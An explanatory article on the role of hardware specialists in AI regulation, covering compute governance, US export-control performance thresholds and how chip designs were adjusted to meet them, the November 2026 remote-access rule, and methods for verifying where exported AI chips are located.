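# Hardware specialists in AI regulation: what they do and why more may be needed

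## What is a hardware-focused regulatory role, and why does AI regulation need one?

A hardware specialist in AI regulation uses practical experience with chips, firmware, servers, networks or data centres to write, apply or check rules about artificial intelligence. The work exists because governments have begun to regulate AI through the machines it runs on. The United States requires licences to export advanced chips. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. Researchers have also sketched treaties under which states would check each other's use of computing power ("compute").

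### From the chip to the data centre

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does these calculations a few at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, with fast memory beside them to keep them supplied with data. Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, is the usual example, and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is another. *AI hardware*, a career review by Erich Grunewald for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that AI chips run these workloads tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficiently than general-purpose processors.

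Training a large model takes many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Manufacturers therefore mount several chips in a server (Nvidia's DGX H100 holds eight), and cables and switches join the servers into a cluster. For the same reason, developers usually keep the chips for one training run in one facility. A data centre houses the cluster and supplies its power and cooling. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) put the power draw of an eight-chip server at about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud arm had announced would need more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Clusters have grown considerably since then, but the same calculation applies.

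Most developers rent their chips from cloud providers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China. Running a trained model for users is called "inference". A single reply takes little compute, but inference as a whole takes more than training does.

Regulating chips requires some vocabulary from security engineering. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. A root of trust is a small piece of circuitry and code, fixed at manufacture, that checks the rest of the chip without being checked by any other part of it. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or state, which an outsider can verify. In a typical design, the root of trust computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware at start-up and signs it with a secret key that the maker put into the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature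 came from a genuine chip and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware. This shows which firmware the chip loaded but not what the owner then computed, and it is worthless if somebody has extracted the key.

### Why regulators look to hardware

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which is very easy to copy and therefore hard to restrict. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. While one user is using a chip, another cannot, and whoever holds the chip can cut off a user's access.

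Their case, which is still the standard statement of the argument, adds that large clusters are easy to spot, because they fill buildings the size of several football fields, cost up to billions of dollars and need permits and power contracts. Chips can also be counted and have published speeds, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. And very few firms produce advanced chips, so a rule that binds a handful of companies can reach most of the world's supply. At the time of writing, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced.

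None of this would matter if developers could do without the chips. They couldn't, at least then. The compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Developers paid for it because performance improves fairly predictably as training compute rises, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. (Whether compute will stay this important is a matter of dispute.)

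With most products, regulators wait and police harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues argue that this is not enough for AI, because copies of a finished model can run on modest hardware in places no inspector knows about, and thieves can steal unreleased models. Training, by contrast, happens on a large enough scale to detect. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the same work for the public, compares this with nuclear regulation, which concentrates on uranium because it takes long and expensive processing. It also describes a proposed world registry of AI chips, in which makers and resellers would record every transfer, and the worry that a registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". Sastry and colleagues present their proposals as exploratory.

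The argument's proponents acknowledge its limits. An owner can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data centre reveals little about what runs there, because most large ones mainly house general-purpose machines. A small specialised model with dangerous abilities may need so little compute that it falls below any threshold.

I would add a doubt about one word.

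Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none of them has an independent technical means of checking them. Both statements can be true if they refer to different things. A chip's top speed is on its data sheet, but somebody has to work out what a developer did with ten thousand of those chips over three months.

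Ansari, who works in a school of computing and engineering, also complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists have written nearly all of the literature on governing AI through hardware. In Ansari's view, they invoke ideas such as "hardware kill switches" without asking whether anyone can build them, at what cost, and against which adversary. An engineer might be expected to make this criticism, but Sastry and colleagues concede much of it, acknowledging that some of their ideas were in pilot use in 2024 and others still needed fundamental research.

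### The public bodies

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes, licenses and enforces export controls, including those on AI chips.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the compute threshold.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, sits within the standards agency NIST and works on testing and standards for AI models.
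- The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, without a statutory mandate.

BIS is the only one of these bodies whose daily work centres on hardware. The two institutes mostly examine models, which is a job for machine-learning and security researchers. The AI Office deals with hardware mainly when it has to assess a compute figure.

### The roles and what each must know

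The titles below describe tasks. An agency may give several of them to one person, or buy one in from outside.

| Role | Task | Main knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing engineer | Decides whether a chip or server falls under an export rule, and what the buyer could do with it | Chip architecture, semiconductor manufacturing |
| Field inspector | Visits a site to confirm that exported machines are there and in their declared use | Data-centre engineering, server hardware, networking |
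| Enforcement analyst or expert witness | Traces diverted goods and explains technical evidence to investigators and courts | Semiconductor supply chains, chip architecture, firmware |
| Compute-measurement specialist | Estimates the compute behind a training run and tests the developer's own figure | Chip architecture, networking, distributed training |
| Verification engineer | Designs, or tries to break, devices by which one party checks another | Hardware security, cryptography, networking |
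| Policy adviser | Tells officials and legislators what hardware can and cannot do | Some of everything above |

Field inspectors may need hardware knowledge to check what a company declares. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s at one site. At eight to a server, that makes 1,250 servers, which draw about 12.75 megawatts at full load. If the building's power supply can't carry that load, the declaration is wrong or the chips are somewhere else. If the power is sufficient but the network links are too slow for training, the inspector has reason to question a claim that the site is used for training. An inspector who doesn't know how to make these checks can still count servers, but could be fooled by a dishonest operator who has staged them.

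Verification engineers have to balance conflicting requirements. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), an online essay that made an early case for this kind of career, describes possible devices on network switches that identify unusually large training runs, and counters on chips that let an agency see how much computing an organisation has done. Ideally, such a device would be secure and cheap, preserve the user's privacy, and show or resist tampering. The essay acknowledges that making devices completely tamper-proof may be impossible, but suggests that making them "prohibitively expensive to tamper with at scale" might be enough. It also calls for people who understand heat and electromagnetism to find hidden data centres by their emissions, and for security staff within the regulator, since developers will share sensitive data more readily with an agency that can protect it.

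A hardware adviser often helps by lowering policymakers' expectations. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper, said policymakers love hardware and assume it will simply work. He tells them that it isn't secure by default, and that the iPhone's security took years of effort. He preferred to reuse existing mechanisms and, where possible, keep chips with cloud providers. A provider can reinstall the firmware and check its integrity when a rental ends. This is much harder once a chip is in a customer's hands abroad.

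Sources differ on how much hardware knowledge is needed. Grunewald says that the most needed expertise comes only after some years of studying or working with hardware. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a later career review, says that people with fairly modest credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science, often find their skills highly valued in Washington. They disagree less if they are describing different jobs. An adviser who can explain a compute threshold to a senator's staff needs far less hardware knowledge than an engineer who must judge whether an attacker could extract a signing key from a chip.

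### Where the forecast of growing demand comes from

The 2022 essay argued that AI rules require enforcement and that engineers would have to develop the methods, because good enough ones didn't exist. Its model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on a broad range of equipment to verify that states comply with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. This argument is a reason to want more engineers in the field, but it doesn't yet predict that anyone will pay them.

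Grunewald went further in his review, which 80,000 Hours first published in September 2023, and expected people with hardware expertise to be in particularly high demand in policy and research. He wrote it as a contractor while on the staff of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. According to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*, the review builds on his work in its compute governance team. 80,000 Hours makes the strongest prediction in *Technical governance*, which cites a congressional vote from January 2026 and so dates from then or later. Discussing BIS and NIST, it expects "many new hardware-focused regulatory roles in the next few years" and refers readers to Grunewald's review for more.

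The review is much more tentative than the sentence that cites it. Grunewald was unsure whether AI policy had advanced far enough for the US government to want to hire hardware experts directly. He wrote that policymakers might at some point see the value of such knowledge, and that demand would then be high. He could not say whether the field needed many more experts or relatively few, but noted that one knowledgeable person could add a lot on some neglected topics. The researchers he spoke to reported a strong need in 2023 but were less sure it would last until 2028. Grunewald thought access to compute itself, however, would very likely remain vital for at least that long.

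He was also writing for readers who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and he counted only the small group already working on hardware with that aim. The labour market for civil service engineers who process export licences is different. All three pieces come from people who hope to attract talent to the field, and none includes figures on vacancies, budgets or caseloads.

The forecast contains several claims, and some could be true without the others. The most modest is that the work will grow, with more licences to decide, more shipments to trace, more compute figures to check and perhaps a treaty to verify. That depends on laws, trade and politics, and it could happen even if no engineers are hired.

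The early history of the chip controls supports the further claim that the tasks need hardware knowledge. According to 80,000 Hours, the US set a performance threshold in October 2022, and within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to pass. Other tasks look more clerical. Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, and requiring them to verify their customers' identities calls mostly for the skills of a bank's compliance department.

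The least supported claim is that regulators themselves will employ these specialists. *Technical governance* points out that governments often rely on private auditors because the expertise is in the private sector, and Grunewald mentions experts who advise policymakers while keeping a job in industry. Chip makers, contractors and think tanks could do much of the work. A regulator would still need someone who could tell whether the outside expert was right, but that might take a few people rather than the many forecast.

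## What must a regulator know about a chip to decide whether it may be exported?

Before a company ships an AI chip abroad, it has to classify the chip by finding the entry on the US control list that describes it. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers the servers and other equipment that contain them. Classifying a chip involves comparing its data sheet with a number in the regulation, which is harder than it sounds because the data sheet gives several speeds for the same chip and only one of them counts under the regulation. The manufacturer also usually knows the regulation and may have designed the chip with its limits in mind.

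### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these the chip could do per second at its theoretical peak. The formula doubles this figure because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is how many bits each number takes up. A typical AI chip works about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from changing the score by quoting a different format. If formats give different scores, the highest score counts.

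An engineer can check the H100's figure from its design. The server version has 132 processing cores. Each can do 2,048 MACs on 16-bit numbers per clock tick, and the clock ticks about 1.83 billion times a second. That comes to roughly 495 trillion MACs a second, and 2 × 495 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830.

Using Nvidia's headline speed for the H100 would double the TPP. That speed applies when half of the numbers in a table are zeros, which the chip can skip, but the rule counts only "dense" arithmetic, without that shortcut. Treating "H100" as one product is another easy mistake. Nvidia also sold it as a plug-in card with fewer active cores and a lower clock speed, and the card's TPP is only about 12,100.

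The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die (the piece of silicon) in square millimetres. The H100's die is 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4. The area includes only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors, which chipmakers adopted at around the 16-nanometre generation. Otherwise a maker could lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

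### How Nvidia designed around the thresholds

Most of the history of the controls concerns the chips in this table, all of them Nvidia's. "Link speed" is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and "memory speed" is the rate at which it reads its own memory.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
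| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 GB/s. The A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia slowed its links to 400 GB/s without reducing its processing speed and sold the modified chip to China as the A800. It later turned the H100 into the H800 in the same way. The drafters had good reason to consider link speed, since chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly, but they missed how little performance a chip loses when its links slow down. An engineer would have had to foresee that programmers can hide much of the delay by sending data while the chip calculates. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported that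 it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by replacing the link test with a density test, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density test guards against a maker who cuts a large chip into small ones that a buyer could wire together again. Each quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. Exporters also had to notify BIS before exporting chips in a "grey zone" below these levels, which started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more.

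Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell just under both limits of the grey zone. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, and the rule didn't limit memory speed. To write each word of a reply, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The H20 can read a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each (70 gigabytes) about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 replies faster to a single user. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because each reading then serves all of them. To close this gap in the rule, an engineer in 2023 would have had to expect that running models would come to matter as much as training them.

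BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* (2024), the controls had until then covered only the processing side of AI hardware. The new controls applied to high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate part, but the same memory could still go to China inside a finished Nvidia H20 chip. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and that summer it agreed to grant licences.

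BIS also had to consider chips whose performance had not been declared honestly. A foundry makes chips to a customer's design and may not know what TPP the finished product will have. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore presumes that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090. The foundry or packaging company can overcome this presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packager attests that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. A packager can estimate the number of transistors from the area of the silicon and the manufacturing process, without relying on the customer's data sheet.

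### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it was more than three times over the 2023 limit. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) extended this permission to AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS would review applications case by case instead of presuming denial, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reported. At the same time, the United States raised tariffs on chips in that performance range.

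BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reserves this treatment for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, as does the MI325X, narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of about 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s, does not. The new ceiling adds memory speed to the test but leaves out link speed, which the 2022 rule used.

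The other conditions concern the sale. A maker may ship to China at most half the volume of the product that it sells to US customers, and it must certify that the exports won't cause shortages for US buyers. The buyer must check its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product's performance, which gives hardware specialists work outside the government.

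*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. Licensing work can evidently grow without leading to much trade.

### The November 2026 rule

Someone can use a chip without owning it or being in the same country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was already a top customer of several American cloud companies and that many Chinese firms were using data centres in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. No chip threshold could have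 closed this gap, because the chips were going to countries that were allowed to have them.

BIS announced an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, and the rule took effect three days later. It is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The capacity may be in one data centre or spread over several "linked" ones.

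National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the duty can also arise after delivery. If a foreign data centre starts renting that much capacity to such a company, its operator needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, provided that someone files monthly reports listing the parties, the product and its exact model number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. The model number matters because products with the same name can have different TPPs, as the two H100s do. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has its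 own licence requirement, with an exception for deals among preapproved entities.

BIS says some of this was already illegal. Its 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and BIS now reads that phrase to include a company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this reading will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has legal authority to regulate renting capacity at all, because BIS itself had pressed Congress for a law on remote access.

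### How much is 12 million TPP?

| Nvidia product | TPP per chip | Chips to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100, plug-in card | 12,100 | about 990 |
| H100 or H200, server version | 15,830 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 335 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 86 |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar press estimate of about 750 H100s. These would fill 95 eight-chip servers drawing roughly one megawatt, a small installation by current standards. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about a year to do the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's extra duties begin. The threshold is stricter than the closest comparable limit in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has rescinded. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion”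 Rulemaking* describes that rule's exception for up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s, although the limit applied to shipments and not to rented capacity.

Whether the newest chips need a licence under this test depends on how one reads the definition of TPP. Nvidia's launch figures for Rubin give one speed for training and a higher one for inference. The higher figure relies on hardware that compresses data on the fly. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips, and a rack has about 10 million TPP on the training figure, which means it needs no licence. On the inference figure it has over 14 million and needs one. Somebody has to decide whether the faster mode is still dense arithmetic, and a lawyer can't do that from the text of the definition alone.

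### What counts as linked, and other technical questions

Under the licensing regulations, in the August 2026 text reproduced by CustomsMobile, applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in a mixed fleet. A customer renting 300 server H100s, 100 B200s and 800 A100s would have a total of about 12.3 million TPP (4.75 million + 3.6 million + 3.99 million), which is over the line. A fleet's total can overstate its useful computing power. The GB300 gets its score of 60,000 from 4-bit arithmetic and would score 40,000 at 8 bits, so a developer who rents GB300s to train at 8 bits gets much less useful power than the total suggests. The total also doesn't reflect that the A100s in the example fleet may be too slow to work alongside the B200s.

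Law firms also describe the threshold differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to capacity provided to "a" restricted company, whereas Holland & Knight uses the plural. If six Chinese customers each rent 2.5 million TPP from one data centre, the two readings give opposite results.

"Linked" is harder to apply. Katten says it covers sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, but to a network engineer these are quite different things. Two sites can share out a chatbot's users over an ordinary connection, because each reply needs only one site. Training one model across both sites is far more demanding, because the chips must keep combining their results and a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Most cloud companies routinely balance workloads and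 copy data between sites, so under a broad reading nearly all their sites would count as linked. A narrow reading would let a provider split a customer's chips between two buildings without the buildings counting as linked.

The technology is moving towards the broad reading. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google designed its Virgo network to run a whole campus as a single system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to join clusters in different regions. An official deciding a case would want to see the capacity of the cables and the settings of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. If one queue can send a job to both sites, they are effectively linked. But the operator can change the scheduler's settings in an afternoon, so the finding wouldn't stay reliable for long.

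Another exception covers commercial recommendation systems, the software that ranks products or videos for users. A data centre can provide any amount of computing for this purpose if the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for it and the company files a report. Older recommendation systems are recognisable because they spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables and comparatively little on arithmetic. Newer ones often use the same kind of neural network as a chatbot, and the two can look alike from the outside. The filed report alone gives BIS no records to search, so a serious check would also need job records, samples of the code and some assurance that the chips can't run anything else. Because the use must be exclusive, an inspector could disprove the company's claim by finding a single language model among the jobs.

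### What happens in a licensing case

An application for AI chips must state the aggregate TPP of each item, and BIS encourages applicants to explain the calculation in a letter. A licensing engineer would first repeat the calculation, using the exact model number, the dense speed and the right die area. The engineer would then check whether the quantity, networking and cooling suit the declared purpose, and consider what else the buyer could do with the same machines. If BIS grants the licence, the engineer can help write verifiable conditions, but finding out where the chips went is a separate job. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also review applications, and each has its own technical staff.

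For an ordinary H100, the calculation takes minutes and BIS needs to do it only once per model, whereas the ownership question comes up again with every buyer. Under the November rule, suppliers have to find out who owns or controls a data centre's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that they may also need to know about the customers' customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a supplier "knows" of a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of it. These are problems for lawyers, corporate investigators and intelligence analysts, so the rule's largest extension of the controls probably creates more work for them than for engineers, even though its threshold is in TPP.

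Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* investigation which found that the approved H200 buyers and server assemblers included firms with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. A regulator could not have learned this from the chip's data sheet. An engineer might still be the first to notice that something is wrong with an order, for instance when a small web-hosting firm applies for liquid-cooled racks but its building has no liquid cooling.

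## What does it take to find out where exported chips have gone?

An export licence names a buyer, a place and a quantity, and any of these can become wrong within a week of delivery. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a dishonest buyer can move one across a border with a van and a misleading customs form. To find it, a regulator can follow the sales records, send someone to the site, measure how long the chips take to respond to a signal, or rely on monitoring software from the chips' maker.

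### Sales records and serial numbers

An AI chip normally carries a serial number both on a label and in its memory, where software on the server can read it. The maker sells the chip to a company that assembles servers, and the server may pass through a distributor before it reaches a data centre. If each seller records the serial numbers of the chips it sells and who bought them, an investigator who finds a chip in the wrong country can follow the sales records until one company can't say where the chip went.

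This works well once somebody has found the chip. Records are much less useful for showing that a chip has gone missing, because a smuggler's paperwork may be in order up to the last sale, and the last buyer may be a shell company. Investigators then have to check who owns the buyer and whether it could plausibly use what it bought. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, mapped several routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also traced the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

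People who read company registers can do most of this work, but they need an engineer's help to identify the goods. A customs form may list only an assembler's model number, and the same server chassis can hold controlled chips, uncontrolled chips or none.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a central registry of chips to support the technical checks. The registry would give regulators a list of the chips that should be at each site. Without that list, an inspector can count machines but can't tell whether they are the right ones.

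### End-use checks

BIS stations export control officers abroad to check the paperwork against what is at the buyer's site. Before BIS grants a licence, an officer can visit the buyer to see whether the company exists and whether its building could house the machines. After delivery, an officer can return to confirm that the machines arrived and that the buyer is using them as declared. If BIS can't complete a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to export American goods to that company.

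An officer generally needs the host government's agreement and the operator's cooperation, so the operator has time to prepare. An operator who has sold 500 chips could borrow 500 from another site for the day. The officer would then count the right number of chips and could detect the swap only from their serial numbers, so the officer should ask to read those rather than only tour the site.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) makes a related objection to the bill discussed below, which is that it allows "periodic" audits. These need not be random or at short notice, unlike some nuclear inspections. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

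Inspecting a site by video is cheaper than travelling there. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera around the building and choose which rack to open. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that operators can stage or manipulate a video tour more easily than a physical visit, for instance with AI-generated video.

### How many chips an inspector has to look at

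An inspector at a site with 10,000 chips doesn't need to examine all of them. Suppose 5% are missing. If the inspector picks one entry at random from the list of chips that should be there, the chance of finding that chip in place is 0.95. The chance of finding every chip in place after *n* random picks is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

So 59 picks give a slightly more than 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The same number works for a site with 100,000 chips, because the chance depends on the share of chips missing rather than the size of the site.

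Smaller thefts take more effort to find. Dividing three by the missing share gives the approximate number of chips an inspector needs to sample, which is about 300 if 1% are gone. At the 10,000-chip site, 1% is 100 chips, or roughly 1.6 million TPP of H100s. A smuggler who takes a few chips from each of many sites is therefore much harder to catch by sampling than one who empties a hall.

The calculation also assumes that each pick is independent. Chips sit eight to a server, and a thief would probably take whole servers. An inspector who saves time by checking all 64 chips in eight neighbouring servers has checked more than 59 chips but made only about eight independent picks. If the thief took servers at random, the chance of finding a gap falls to about 34%. The inspector should instead pick 59 servers at random from the list and visit each one, even if they are far apart.

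The inspector also has to decide what counts as a gap. Chips fail, and an honest operator will have some away for repair, so the inspector needs the repair records and some way to confirm them with the supplier. A dishonest operator might fill an empty slot with a cheaper card that carries a copied label. Reading the serial number through the operator's software is better than reading the label, but the operator controls that software too. The surest test is for the inspector to connect their own equipment and have the chip sign a message, using the attestation method from the first section.

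Even small samples can deter theft. Checking ten randomly chosen chips would expose the 5% theft about 40% of the time, and four unannounced visits with ten checks each would raise that to about 87%, provided that the operator can't put the chips back between visits.

### Timing a signal

Location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A "landmark" server, whose position the regulator knows and trusts, sends a message to the chip and measures how long the answer takes:

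1. The landmark server chooses a random number that it has never used before, starts a clock and sends the number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in attestation, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file for that serial number.
4. The regulator turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The random number must be new each time, or the operator could record an old answer and replay it.

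If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the landmark. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious regulator uses the larger figure, because someone cheating might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre.

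Whether 1,500 km is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest Chinese province, so a 10-millisecond answer to a landmark in Singapore shows that the chip is in neither Hainan nor mainland China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need an answer in less than a millisecond to show the same thing. With several landmarks, the regulator can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes a chip contacting a dozen or more landmarks spread over a wide area.

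An operator can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive sooner than light could carry it, so added delay can only enlarge the circle and make the chip look farther away. A chip in Shenzhen therefore can't pass for one in Singapore if the landmark is in Singapore. This protection holds only if the system treats each delay as a maximum distance. A cruder system that treats it as an exact distance can be fooled, because an operator could choose delays that match a false position.

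Honest operators can also have slow networks, which will sometimes make their chips look too far away. One slow answer should therefore lead to another test rather than an accusation.

Signing takes time too, and every millisecond of it adds 150 km to the circle's radius. The regulator can subtract the shortest time the chip could take to sign. If an attacker finds a quicker way to sign, the regulator will have subtracted too much and the circle will be too small. Somebody has to measure that minimum time on real chips, including chips that an attacker has modified to run faster.

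The method also assumes that the signing key is still in the chip, because the timing measures the distance to the key. If an attacker copies the key, an ordinary computer next to the landmark can sign on behalf of a chip thousands of kilometres away, and the timing will look correct. The circuitry and firmware around the root of trust are meant to protect the key, and checking that they do takes a hardware-security laboratory.

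GPS would give a more precise position, but IAPS considers delay-based checks harder to falsify and precise enough for export enforcement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, citing CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Light travels that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so a busy network or a badly placed landmark would easily make the estimate less accurate.

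Companies have used location verification commercially, and a demonstration for AI security purposes succeeded on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company tracks its own TPUs in a similar way to guard against theft. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

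The cost is low partly because the system does so little. It can't locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because they have no power, or chips in a data centre that its owner has deliberately cut off from the internet. A chip's failure to respond is a reason to look for it, but doesn't show where it is. IAPS suggests using timing as the first check and ordering a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at CSET compared costs and benefits and similarly favour signal timing, supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

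Engineers have other ideas for owners who don't want to report a position at all. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one, in which neighbouring systems keep confirming that they are still together. This would reveal the theft of a few servers from a large hall, but not the relocation of the entire hall.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

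In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers who wanted to monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified publicly to a Senate committee, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. These cloud companies, which specialise in renting out AI chips, would use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

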